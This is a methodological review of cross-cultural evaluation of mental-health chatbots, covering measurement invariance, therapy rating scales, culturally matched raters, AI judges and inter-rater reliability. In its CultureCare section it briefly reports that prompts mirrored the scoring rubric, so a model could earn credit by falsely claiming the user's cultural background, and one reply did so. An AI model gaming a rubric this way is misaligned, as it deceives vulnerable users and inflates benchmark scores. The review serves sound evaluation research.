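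The cultural explanation is that a lack of empathy is more ambiguous than empathy, so people interpret it using expectations that vary between cultures. One person might find a brisk app rude, while another who dislikes fuss might find it considerate. Schmidmaier and colleagues support this explanation by pointing out that the gap was larger for emotional responsiveness than for understanding and trust, as they consider emotional reactions more likely to depend on culture.

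In the English ratings, however, emotional responsiveness was also where the apps scored lowest.

The gap was larger where the English median was lower: 9 points at a median of 59, 35 at 23, 41 at 18, and 52 at 7. Anything that pulls low ratings up towards 60 would produce this pattern, whether politeness, carelessness or culture.

The videos themselves could also explain the result. Schmidmaier and colleagues translated each script separately and gave it a new synthetic Mandarin voice, so a slightly warmer script or voice could have raised only the apps' ratings. They argue that a general translation artefact would have shifted all four ratings equally, but this doesn't rule out differences introduced in individual videos.

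No single explanation accounts for everything, and several may have contributed. Schmidmaier and colleagues sensibly treat the gap as an upper limit on the cultural difference. They argue that if the cultural explanation is right, a gap should remain for the non-empathic systems once researchers match recruitment and correct for response style. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* demonstrates one way to make that correction. Its participants also rated 30 fictional people from short descriptions. Everyone read the same descriptions, so the researchers could estimate how much each sample favoured the ends or the middle of the scale. Correcting for this changed how the samples ranked on conscientiousness. PETS participants could rate a few fictional systems in the same way, although a cultural difference in how people judge those systems would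 look like a difference in response style.

### Why passing the test doesn't settle the matter

An invariance test can detect a response habit, such as politeness, only if it affects some statements more than others. Suppose every statement has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 0.8, and a participant's real perception of an app is 10. Her frank answers would average 18. If politeness adds 40 points to each answer, they average 58, the same as those of a frank participant whose perception is 60. The model fits both people equally well and assigns both a perception of 60.

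The test also covers only the statements in the scale. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese people tend to prefer practical advice to direct emotional validation, and that empathy in China relies more on tone and context than on talking openly about feelings. PETS has a statement about support in coping with an emotional situation but none about whether the advice was useful or the system tactful. If Chinese users care most about those things, all ten statements could work identically in both languages and the scale would still miss much of what makes a system good for them. Interviews with users could reveal this kind of construct bias, which factor analysis of the existing answers can't detect.

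### Scales borrowed from therapy research

Many AI studies use scales that psychologists developed for human therapists. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, for example, used a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) to measure the relationship between parents and a chatbot. The WAI covers agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and the emotional bond. Researchers have studied it for decades, and McGill University's *Working Alliance Inventory (WAI)* page lists versions in 23 languages.

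Very little of that research tests whether the versions are comparable. Paap and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the WAI's measurement properties, in 16 languages, and only seven examined invariance. Three of those looked at changes over the course of treatment rather than differences between groups. The results were inconsistent. One study with samples from Sweden and the United States found that fit differed between them. The only study with a satisfactory result was German, and the reviewers rated its methods inadequate because the sample was too small.

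The WAI may also have gaps in its content. Its developers derived the questions from a theory and consulted experts, but not clients. Of 25 later studies that examined the content of the WAI or its adaptations, only nine involved patients. *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents* (Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues) found notable shortcomings in cross-cultural validity even in the best scales.

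Showing that a scale is invariant across one set of groups doesn't show that it is invariant across another. In *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, four questions from a different alliance scale reached the scalar level across three treatment groups in a trial of internet therapy. Researchers can therefore compare scores on those questions across the three treatments, but they would need a new test to compare scores across two languages.

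Clients usually rate their own therapy with the WAI. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is for trained observers, who listen to 20 minutes of a session, rate qualities such as empathy and count behaviours such as affirmations. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* page lists versions in eight languages besides English. Researchers in Japan have based a study of AI judges on the MITI.

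The most relevant evidence comes from a trial for people over 60 with alcohol problems in Denmark, Germany and the United States. *Differences in the delivery of motivational interviewing across three countries* compares MITI scores from its sessions. Therapists in all three countries followed the same manuals and had similar training, but their scores still differed after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics. American therapists scored 0.37 points higher than Danish ones on empathy and partnership, and affirmed their clients more often. Complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client has said, made up a larger share of all reflections in Denmark, by 17 percentage points over the United States and 26 over Germany.

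The researchers suggest that therapists may have adapted to local norms, for instance because Danes and Germans may be less used to affirmations. If so, a Danish therapist who affirms less isn't necessarily worse, but she will score lower because affirmations raise the MITI score.

Differences between raters would explain the scores equally well. Raters scored sessions from their own country, so a strict Danish team would produce the same scores as restrained Danish therapists. The teams had practised together on 20 English recordings, which should have brought their standards closer. But the study measured reliability only within each team, and the American site's single regular rater didn't speak Spanish and so couldn't assess the Spanish sessions. Separating the effects of therapists and raters would require bilingual raters to score sessions from more than one country.

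The third scale, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, has 11 items on a therapist's skill in CBT. Clinical trials conventionally treat a total of 40 as competent. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, trained raters reached an ICC of 0.61 on 15 sessions and agreed in 93% of them on whether the therapist had passed. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, a Swedish study by Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), found that scores on a four-item version of the revised scale matched earlier expert scores fairly well, with ICCs from 0.71 to 0.88.

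Neither study compared languages. If Swedish raters were three points stricter than American ones, a therapist or chatbot that deserved a 42 would fail.

### From users' answers to expert and AI ratings

The same methods work well for benchmarks in which many users rate a chatbot on a shared questionnaire. Expert ratings are harder to analyse because the score also depends on who gives it. Researchers then have to add a term for each rater's strictness to the statistical model, and they need enough raters to distinguish a difference between countries from differences between individuals. K-Bench had six clinicians. If three had been German and three Japanese, a difference between the groups could have reflected how strict those six people happened to be, however many transcripts they rated.

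Adding expert raters takes a lot of training time. In *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, MITI raters each received 120 hours of initial training. At that rate, training 200 raters per language, as many people as the PETS study had, would take 48,000 hours for two languages.

Factor analysis also needs several criteria that reflect one underlying quality and apply to every reply. The understanding and trust statements in PETS meet this requirement, because a system that understands a user's goals usually seems to understand her needs too. Many rubrics are closer to checklists. A warm reply can leave out the crisis line, so there is no reason to expect scores for warmth and for including the crisis line to be correlated. HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation, so there is no common scale to test.

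DIF analysis is more adaptable because it also works for pass-or-fail criteria, using a version of the model that predicts the chance of a pass. Researchers could take Korean and English replies that bilingual experts consider equally good and check whether the Korean replies fail a given criterion more often. They would have to trust the experts' matching, because any bias the experts share would affect the comparison.

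An AI judge makes it easy to collect thousands of ratings and run every test described here. But 200 runs of one model are closer to one person answering 200 times than to a sample of 200 people. They can show that this judge treats Korean and English replies differently, but not how Korean counsellors or users would rate those replies.

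## How experts from the culture concerned are used as raters

A team can only learn how Korean counsellors would rate a reply by asking some of them. The ideal rater is a culturally matched expert, meaning a trained counsellor or clinician who shares the language and cultural background of the user in the scenario. These experts are scarce and expensive, and how much they improve a benchmark depends on what the team asks them to do.

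### Five tasks for local experts

| Task | Bias it can reduce |
|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Item bias from situations that local users would find odd, and translation artefacts |
| Marking cultural signals in real messages | Method bias from raters or AI judges who miss what a phrase means locally |
| Revising the criteria | Construct bias |
| Rating replies | Method bias from raters who misread a reply's tone |
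| Checking an AI judge | Method bias from the judge |

Experts can address construct bias directly only by revising the criteria. If a rubric has no criterion for what a user owes her sick mother, a Korean counsellor who only rates replies cannot record that a reply ignored this obligation.

A Bangladeshi project combines several of these tasks. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, collected 625 cases from Facebook posts, a television programme and student questionnaires. Two licensed clinical psychologists wrote model replies in Bangla for 188 of them, and three language models answered the other 437. An AI judge, Grok 4, then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on emotional sensitivity, cultural appropriateness, clarity and ethics. The psychologists reviewed replies that averaged at least 4. Trained annotators, supervised by the psychologists,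 revised those between 2.5 and 4, and the models generated new replies to replace any that scored lower.

The psychologists therefore never saw the rejected replies. If Grok 4 scored a reply too low even though it suited a Bangladeshi user, the reply was discarded before anyone from Bangladesh could review it. Revised replies also had to pass Grok 4's check, so its scores could override the experts' judgement. *SPLIT* (2026) shows why this is a risk, since it found that human and AI scores for cultural grounding were essentially unrelated across 300 replies, though the human scores came from a single annotator. Experts who check an AI judge need to see some of the replies it rejects so that they can catch these errors.

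Grok 4, not local experts, rated the replies for cultural appropriateness. The psychologists' replies averaged 4.6 and the models' averaged between 3.6 and 3.9, but the psychologists and the models had answered different cases.

### CultureCare

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the EACL language technology conference in March 2026, makes the most detailed use of raters from the culture concerned. Its dataset, CultureCare, covers four cultures, which the researchers call Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish. They searched Reddit for posts that combined one of these cultures with mental health, found 9,160, and kept 462 after filtering. Most came with the top-voted reply from another Reddit user.

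Liu and colleagues had annotators from the same culture as each post mark 1,729 distress messages, 1,523 cultural signals and 1,041 support strategies. Another annotator from that culture checked each post. In one post, a student in Paris misses bagels and lox and wants to make his grandparents proud by finding a Jewish partner. The annotator marked the wish about his grandparents as a norm. A rater without that label might treat the post as ordinary homesickness. Liu and colleagues don't report how many annotators they had or whether any had clinical training.

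The team then tested three small models, Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline prompt told the model to reply as a Reddit user. Four others adapted it:

- Role-play told the model to answer as someone from the poster's culture.
- Guidelines gave it principles from a questionnaire on how well counsellors work with clients from other cultures.
- Annotations gave it the distress messages and cultural signals that the annotators had marked.
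- The combined prompt used all three.

OpenAI's o3-mini served as an AI judge and scored the replies from 1 to 5. The combined prompt scored highest on cultural awareness for every model, raising Aya's average from 3.37 to 4.16. Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone is not enough and that guidelines or annotations work better. But role-play scored higher than both on cultural awareness for Llama and two larger models. For Llama, it averaged 3.61, compared with 3.49 for guidelines and 3.44 for annotations. The evidence therefore supports combining the methods more than dismissing role-play.

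The team also recruited two people per culture through Prolific, all fluent in English and the culture's language, to pick the best replies to 30 posts for each model. For cultural awareness, they preferred replies from a prompt that included the annotations, and this held in all 12 combinations of culture and model. This is good evidence that the annotators had marked something useful. The result is less helpful to developers, because real users' messages to a chatbot don't come annotated.

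Agreement between the raters and the AI judge varied widely across the four cultures. Kendall's tau measures how similarly they ranked the five prompts, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The table gives averages over the three models. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how often the raters and the judge picked the same best prompt.

| Culture | Posts | Posts entirely in English | Tau, emotional support | Tau, cultural awareness | Same best prompt |
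|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 110 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 of 6 |
| Chinese | 141 | 131 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 3 of 6 |
| German | 119 | 19 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 1 of 6 |
| Jewish | 92 | 89 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 3 of 6 |

The German results are weak evidence that the judge misunderstands German culture. It gave Llama's German replies almost the same cultural awareness score under all five prompts, between 2.54 and 2.67, so its ranking of the prompts depends on tiny differences. The lowest German tau was −0.6, and two random rankings of five prompts would produce a tau at least that low about 12% of the time. Most of the German posts were also written in German, so language rather than culture could explain the low tau.

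A more general problem with the cultural awareness scores is that the guidelines and the combined prompt gave the models something close to the marking scheme. The guidelines called for understanding the poster's sociopolitical situation, showing knowledge of their culture and seeing the problem in its cultural context. The AI judge scored exactly these three things, and the human raters' instructions described good replies in much the same terms. Those instructions also gave "As someone from a similar cultural background" as an example of a good phrase, so a model could gain credit by falsely claiming to be Chinese, and at least one reply in the paper makes this claim.

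In a separate role, two clinical psychologists helped write the questions for the expert evaluation over two rounds of feedback, then assessed 200 replies for safety and for use in training psychology students. They agreed that the AI replies did not add to the poster's distress in 80% of cases, compared with 28% for replies from Reddit users, which is a low bar. They found full cultural understanding in 67% of the AI replies and partial understanding in 31%.

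However, the two psychologists gave the same answer on cultural understanding only 57% of the time (kappa 0.21). Agreement became perfect once the researchers merged "yes" and "partially", but almost every AI reply falls into that merged category. The researchers also did not match the psychologists to the four cultures. CultureCare therefore has lay raters who share the poster's culture and psychologists who can judge risk, but no culturally matched experts.

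### Ten Korean psychiatrists

*Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling* (Han, So and colleagues, October 2026) does have such a panel. Ten board-certified psychiatrists, with about ten years' experience on average, compared three small models with GPT-4o. A hospital could run the small models on its own computers, which would keep patients' messages private. The researchers trained these models on 1,558 diary entries and counselling replies from a Korean mental health app. AI had drafted the replies, and psychiatrists and psychologists had revised them.

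The ten psychiatrists read 50 new diary entries, each with four replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on four criteria. GPT-5, acting as an AI judge, scored replies on the same criteria. The table compares GPT-4o with the best small model, SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light.

| Criterion | Psychiatrists: A.X | Psychiatrists: GPT-4o | AI judge: A.X | AI judge: GPT-4o |
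|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualization | 3.31 | 3.44 | 2.70 | 2.96 |
| Supportiveness | 3.39 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.30 | 3.29 | 4.38 | 3.72 |
| Safety | 3.11 | 3.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 |

GPT-4o was significantly better on individualization and safety. The other two differences weren't statistically significant, which doesn't prove the models are equally good. The result is still impressive for a model small enough to run locally, although GPT-4o is old by now and had no special training for the task.

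A.X ranked first on cultural appropriateness by only 0.01, which is too small a lead to support Han and colleagues' argument that its ranking highlights the Western bias of globally trained models. The other two small models were trained on the same Korean data but scored below GPT-4o, at 3.05 and 3.08.

The AI judge would have led to a different conclusion, because it put A.X 0.66 ahead on cultural appropriateness. One possible reason is that the researchers had used GPT-5's scores to choose the small models' settings but left GPT-4o on its defaults. On safety, the judge barely distinguished the two models, while the psychiatrists clearly preferred GPT-4o. (Han and colleagues also write that 86% of GPT-4o's safety ratings were 4 or 5. That can't be right, because the average would then be at least 3.58.)

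Agreement among the psychiatrists was low. For cultural appropriateness, the ICC for the average of all ten ratings was 0.575 for A.X and 0.211 for GPT-4o. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating would be about 0.12 for A.X and 0.03 for GPT-4o.

Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's replies sometimes fit Korean norms and sometimes sound Western. But if the psychiatrists had recognised this, the replies' average scores would have varied more and the ICC would have been higher. The replies may instead have been similar in cultural fit, or the psychiatrists may have understood cultural appropriateness differently from one another.

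### One to three people per culture

Most projects have far smaller panels. By the same formula, three of these psychiatrists would reach a reliability of only 0.29 on A.X's cultural appropriateness. Averaging over 50 replies would help, but, as with K-Bench's six clinicians, it couldn't correct for a panel that happened to be unusually strict or traditional. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses three experts to rate 1,000 conversations, so its results still depend heavily on who they were.

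In smaller panels, one person's rating habits can dominate. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, used a psychiatrist and a psychologist to check its scenarios, and one of them gave nearly every case the top score. Four of the five experts in *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) had a European cultural background, and the fifth had an East Asian one. If the fifth expert disagreed with the others, nobody could tell whether the reason was cultural or personal.

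Local experts may also apply imported standards, as Forane and colleagues believe the South African panel did when it gave the Bible passages a low rating. Yet religion is central to some of the nine case studies that a panel member helped write. In one, an eldest child feels that God no longer hears their prayers. It's possible to take a client's faith seriously without quoting scripture, but anyone who based a benchmark only on these ratings would be presenting a secular professional norm as South African.

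The psychologists also objected that "depression" and "anxiety" are too broad to be diagnoses, so the researchers mapped the case studies to disorders in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. One speaker mentions an itching ear and a fear that people are talking behind their back. In many places, people take an itching ear as a sign that someone is talking about them. The list of symptoms for this case omits both the itch and the fear, so a rater who worked from it could give full marks to a reply that ignored them.

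People in one country also differ by class, region, generation and religion. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the US and six European countries about using AI for emotional support. Being religious, married or aged 25 to 44 predicted more positive views, and socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor. Licensed psychologists are nearly all university graduates, so a panel of them may have little in common with poorer users beyond nationality.

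CultureCare's "Arabic" posts come from Muslims, Christians and atheists aged 14 to 40, with roots in countries including Iraq and Saudi Arabia. One is by a gay man from Lebanon whose family became more religious after he came out. The model's reply to him mentions Muslim scholars who affirm LGBTQ+ people. A secular rater from Beirut and a devout one from Riyadh could easily disagree about the quality of that reply. With two raters per culture, the result therefore depends on who signed up.

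Diaspora raters are suitable if the users also belong to the diaspora. Most of CultureCare's Chinese posts came from people in English-speaking countries, and Liu and colleagues chose raters to match. Their results therefore apply more to a student in Melbourne with Chinese parents than to a student in Chengdu. A psychologist who left China 20 years ago may also judge replies by norms that younger people there have given up.

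Larger and more varied panels would solve some of these problems, but they take a lot of time. Annotating a CultureCare post took about ten minutes and checking it another five to seven, or roughly 115 to 130 hours for 462 posts. Ten psychiatrists scoring 200 replies on four criteria produced 8,000 scores for a single country.

### Lay members of the culture or clinicians

Lay raters are much cheaper than experts. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), a benchmark of conversational style, recruited people on Prolific by nationality and asked which culture they knew best. The raters earned $20 an hour and took 42 minutes on average, or $14 each. At that rate, thirty raters, enough to include different regions and generations, would cost $420 before fees.

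Using lay raters also makes sense in principle, because most users are lay people. These raters can tell whether a phrase sounds like a friend or a government leaflet, whereas a psychiatrist may have forgotten how clinical words sound to everyone else. Lay raters can also tell whether their own family would laugh at the advice.

The main objection is that people can like a reply that doesn't help them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored replies from three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and replies from people with a psychology background 3.71. As the title indicates, the AI replies also followed a template. Even if someone reading one such reply finds it warm, a user who gets the same pattern every night may not.

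Clinicians are more likely than users to notice when a reply could be harmful. A user who complains about a selfish friend may be delighted when the chatbot agrees, while a counsellor might see that it has encouraged him to drop the last person he talks to. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) assesses more than users' preferences. Two annotators from a university counselling programme checked AI judges' coding of whether replies soothe the user, reframe the problem or endorse what the user says. The psychologists who worked with Liu and colleagues also warned that models might miss clinical red flags.

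It therefore makes sense to have lay people judge tone and cultural fit and clinicians judge safety. Some questions, however, require both kinds of knowledge. For example, whether it is safe to tell a young woman to confide in her father depends on her state of mind and on how fathers like hers tend to react. A local clinician is the best person to judge this, since a lay panel and a foreign clinician working separately could both miss the danger.

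Screening can also remove useful raters. The experts in *Roleplaying with Structure* filled in a depression questionnaire and had to stop rating if they scored 5 or more, the usual threshold for mild symptoms. This rule protects the experts, but applying it to lay raters would exclude many of the people counselling chatbots are meant to help.

### Why a matched panel needs an unmatched one

CultureCare's annotators also rated how empathetic the Reddit users' replies were, giving an average of 3.27 out of 5 to replies to Arabic posts and 2.15 to replies to Chinese posts. Liu and colleagues suggest that people in Arabic and Jewish communities may express support more explicitly. But each group rated only posts and replies from its own culture, so the Chinese annotators may have been stricter. The researchers acknowledge this and call for annotators from outside each culture.

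Invented scores show the problem. Suppose that a Korean panel gives Korean replies 3.5 and an American panel gives American replies 4.0. Three different explanations fit these scores:

| Panel and replies | Korean panel is stricter | Korean replies are weaker | Each panel prefers its own culture's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean panel, Korean replies | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Korean panel, American replies | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
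| American panel, Korean replies | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| American panel, American replies | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A study can distinguish the explanations only if it includes unmatched raters, who supply the middle rows. Matched panels supply only the top and bottom rows, which are identical in all three columns.

Researchers who study how people read emotions in faces have used this balanced design for years. In *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues had American, Indian and Japanese participants judge faces from all three cultures. This let them separate overall differences between the groups from the effect of sharing a culture with the person in the picture.

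Comparing raters from two cultures can be misleading unless both groups judge material from both cultures. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese participants named the emotions in videos of Dutch and Chinese people. Dutch participants were more accurate than Chinese participants by 5 percentage points on posed Dutch expressions and by 2 points on the Chinese videos. With only the Dutch videos, this difference would have looked like an advantage for people judging their own culture. Both groups also found the Chinese expressions easier. If each group had seen only its own culture's videos, the Dutch participants' greater accuracy and the easier Chinese expressions would have partly masked each other.

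Counselling replies are harder to exchange between panels from different cultures than silent videos, because an American panel can't read Korean. Translating the replies introduces artefacts, and bilingual raters may not be typical of either group. CultureCare is an easy place to start, since 320 of its posts are entirely in English and all four groups of raters could read them.

Subtitles have worked reasonably well for rating depression. Targum, Nakagawa and Sato (2013), in *A cross-cultural comparison study of depression assessments conducted in Japan*, showed two interviews with Japanese volunteers acting as patients to 34 Japanese clinicians and 23 American ones, who relied on English subtitles. The two groups' average totals on a standard depression scale were 33.3 and 33.6 for one interview and 29.8 and 30.8 for the other. They differed significantly on 2 of the 20 item scores, both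 in the same interview, where the Americans saw more lassitude and less inability to feel.

So outsiders can sometimes score much as local experts do, at least when rating familiar symptoms with detailed score descriptions. They may find it harder to judge whether a reply is tactful. A model can't simply replace the foreign panel. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) argues for varying the culture of both writer and reader, but its readers are language models playing 15 nationalities, so the results show how models portray people of those nationalities rather than how those people would judge.

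Even the full design shows only that two groups of raters differ. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people in five countries labelled the same posts, and the labels from all five matched on only 56.2% of them. The disagreements came mostly from different readings of sarcasm and from annotators' personal bias on divisive topics, which can vary as much within a country as between countries. Matsumoto (2017) warns in *Methodological Issues Regarding Cross-Cultural Studies of Judgments of Facial Expressions* that countries also differ in ways that aren't cultural, so a difference between groups doesn't by itself justify a claim about culture.

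In the depression ratings, all the Japanese raters were male physicians, with an average of 23 years' experience. The Americans included psychologists and nurses, about half were women, and they averaged 15 years. Any one of profession, sex, seniority or the subtitles could explain why the two groups saw different amounts of lassitude. Culture would be a more convincing explanation if the same difference appeared between Japanese and American physicians of similar age and training.

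## Why raters disagree and how uneven agreement distorts scores

Even clinicians from the same profession and country can disagree about almost every reply they read, so anyone comparing panels from two cultures needs to know how much disagreement is normal within one panel.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI replies to people in distress. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying the severity of the problem and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem admits that the hangovers are affecting work, while another says only that the after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies.

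The three psychiatrists agreed poorly, even though all had trained in the United States and had spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, rating practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written them. The single-rater, absolute-agreement ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

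The paper contradicts itself about the two criteria that concern harm. Its rubric gives a harmless reply a 5, but its results section treats high scores as a sign of more harm. The table shows the psychiatrists' average scores on the other six criteria.

| Criterion | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
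| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Rater A was the most generous on every criterion. Raters B and C gave similar average scores on four of the six criteria, but C was much stricter about boundaries and empathy.

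Jafari and colleagues also conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. This would matter for crisis safety, but the figures behind it are averages over all eight criteria, not just the two on harm. Replies about hallucinations also produced slightly more disagreement than replies about suicide.

The low ICCs may partly reflect how similar the replies were in quality, because the same amount of disagreement lowers an ICC more when the replies are alike. For example, if disagreement has a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.50 when the replies' real quality also has a variance of 0.5, but 0.27 when that variance is 0.185. CounselBench reported much higher agreement, but its replies also differed widely in quality.

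Experts also agree more about some qualities than others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person supports another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55. The experts agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (a weighted kappa of 0.77) and questions about the person's experience (0.76). They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated understanding of that experience (0.29).

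### Three clinical outlooks and a dispute over disclaimers

In interviews after rating the replies, the psychiatrists described three different approaches. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content with a safe reply even if it offered little else. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that people close the chat. Rater C, the only one with a cultural orientation, stressed that a reply suited to one community may be wrong for another.

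These descriptions fit the scores, but the psychiatrists gave them after scoring, and people are good at finding principles to justify what they have already done. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from differing principles and how much from inconsistent scoring.

The raters disagreed most about disclaimers. Rater C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they might consult, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

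Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that calibration would not resolve, but the rubric may be part of the problem. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but contains no mention of being from an AI fits neither description. With separate criteria for the disclaimer and the referral, the psychiatrists could probably have agreed on what each reply contained. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but readers could have seen from the scores that this was the source of the disagreement.

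Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper interprets to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But the positive ICC suggests that their scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together. Differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had reversed the other's ranking.

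Rater C's scores also aren't evidence of a difference between cultures. C is one American-trained psychiatrist with an interest in culture, and C's low scores could just as well come from temperament, other training or a literal reading of the rubric. C's demand for a disclaimer isn't specific to a culture, since C applied it to every user.

### Strictness, preference and error

A simple model helps to separate the reasons why two raters give different scores:

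rating = overall average + reply + group + rater + group × reply + error

"Reply" is how much better or worse than average all groups together rate a reply. "Group" is how generous or strict a panel is, and "rater" is how much more generous or strict one member is than the rest of that panel. "Group × reply" is how much more or less a group likes a particular reply than you would expect from the group's strictness and the reply's general quality. "Error" is everything else, which includes both personal tastes and slips of attention when each person rates each reply once.

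In these invented scores for the woman whose father wants her to take over the bakery, the Korean panel averages 3.3 in both versions, half a point below the American panel.

| Reply | American panel | Korean panel, only stricter | Korean panel, also with different preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what she wants | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Suggests involving an aunt | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In the "only stricter" version, the Korean panel takes half a point off both replies, so their order stays the same. In the other version, an interaction of 0.15 points also favours the first reply in the American panel and the second in the Korean one, which is enough to reverse the order.

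Only the interaction between rater group and reply gives one group a different ranking that persists however many of its members take part. Strictness doesn't change the ranking as long as everyone rates every reply, because it shifts all the scores together. Random error can put replies in the wrong order, but the mistakes tend to cancel out as more people rate.

If raters see different replies, differences in their strictness can change the ranking, because a model that happens to get the strict raters will look worse than it is. CounselBench limits this problem by having each practitioner rate all four replies to a question.

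Cultural differences in ratings must also be tied to a model's style to affect its average score. If Korean raters like some of a model's replies more than Americans do and others less, the differences largely cancel out over hundreds of replies. The differences remain in the average if the model suggests involving relatives in every reply and one group consistently rates that advice higher.

Individual raters can differ over a model's style in the same way. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5. Rater C gave nearly everything a 2, so the other two probably gave GPT-5 higher marks than the other models. If so, a benchmark using only Rater A might have put GPT-5 clearly ahead on this criterion, while one using only Rater C would have shown almost no difference between the models.

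Generalizability theory estimates how much each source of variation, such as the rater or the text, contributes to the variance in ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated scores, with three AI models as the raters. Differences in the models' strictness contribute 4.8% of the variance, and differences in which texts they score higher contribute 9.5%. A single score from one model has a reliability of 0.74 for ranking texts. Reliability drops to 0.67 when the score's absolute level matters, not just the ranking, because differences in strictness then also count as error.

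### How many raters a reliable score needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average becomes as raters join the panel. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The psychiatrists' single-rater reliability for actionability was about 0.27. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises reliability to about 0.53 (3 × 0.27 / (1 + 2 × 0.27)). If single-rater reliability were 0.50, averaging three ratings would raise it to 0.75.

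| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three | Raters needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (boundaries) | 0.22 | 42 |
| 0.27 (actionability) | 0.53 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 |

Suppose a benchmark uses three raters in each of two languages, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.27 and 0.50. Scores will be less precise in the first language, even though using equal numbers of raters looks fair. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the first panel will rank two randomly chosen replies in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and the second about 17%.

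Uneven reliability can also make an AI judge look biased. Even if a judge measured quality perfectly in both languages, its correlation with the human scores couldn't exceed the square root of those scores' reliability. That limit is 0.73 in the first language and 0.87 in the second. A team that didn't know this might conclude that the judge is less accurate in the first language, when only the reliability of the human scores differs.

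The formula holds only if the new raters resemble the old ones. Ratings from forty-two American psychiatrists would reliably estimate how American psychiatrists view boundaries, but not how psychiatrists in Seoul view them.

### Agreement in four languages

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) reports agreement figures in several languages, although for general conversation rather than counselling. A language model played a user chatting about everyday events, such as spilling coffee on a keyboard or passing a driving test, and chatbots replied. The researchers then picked 100 dialogues per language. In English, Chinese, French and Portuguese, two annotators with a background in linguistics marked problems such as a lack of empathy and rated each dialogue from 1 to 5.

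| Language | Alpha, overall quality | Alpha, lack of empathy | Same answer on lack of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.48 | 91% |
| Chinese | 0.26 | 0.54 | 94% |
| French | 0.35 | 0.39 | 97% |
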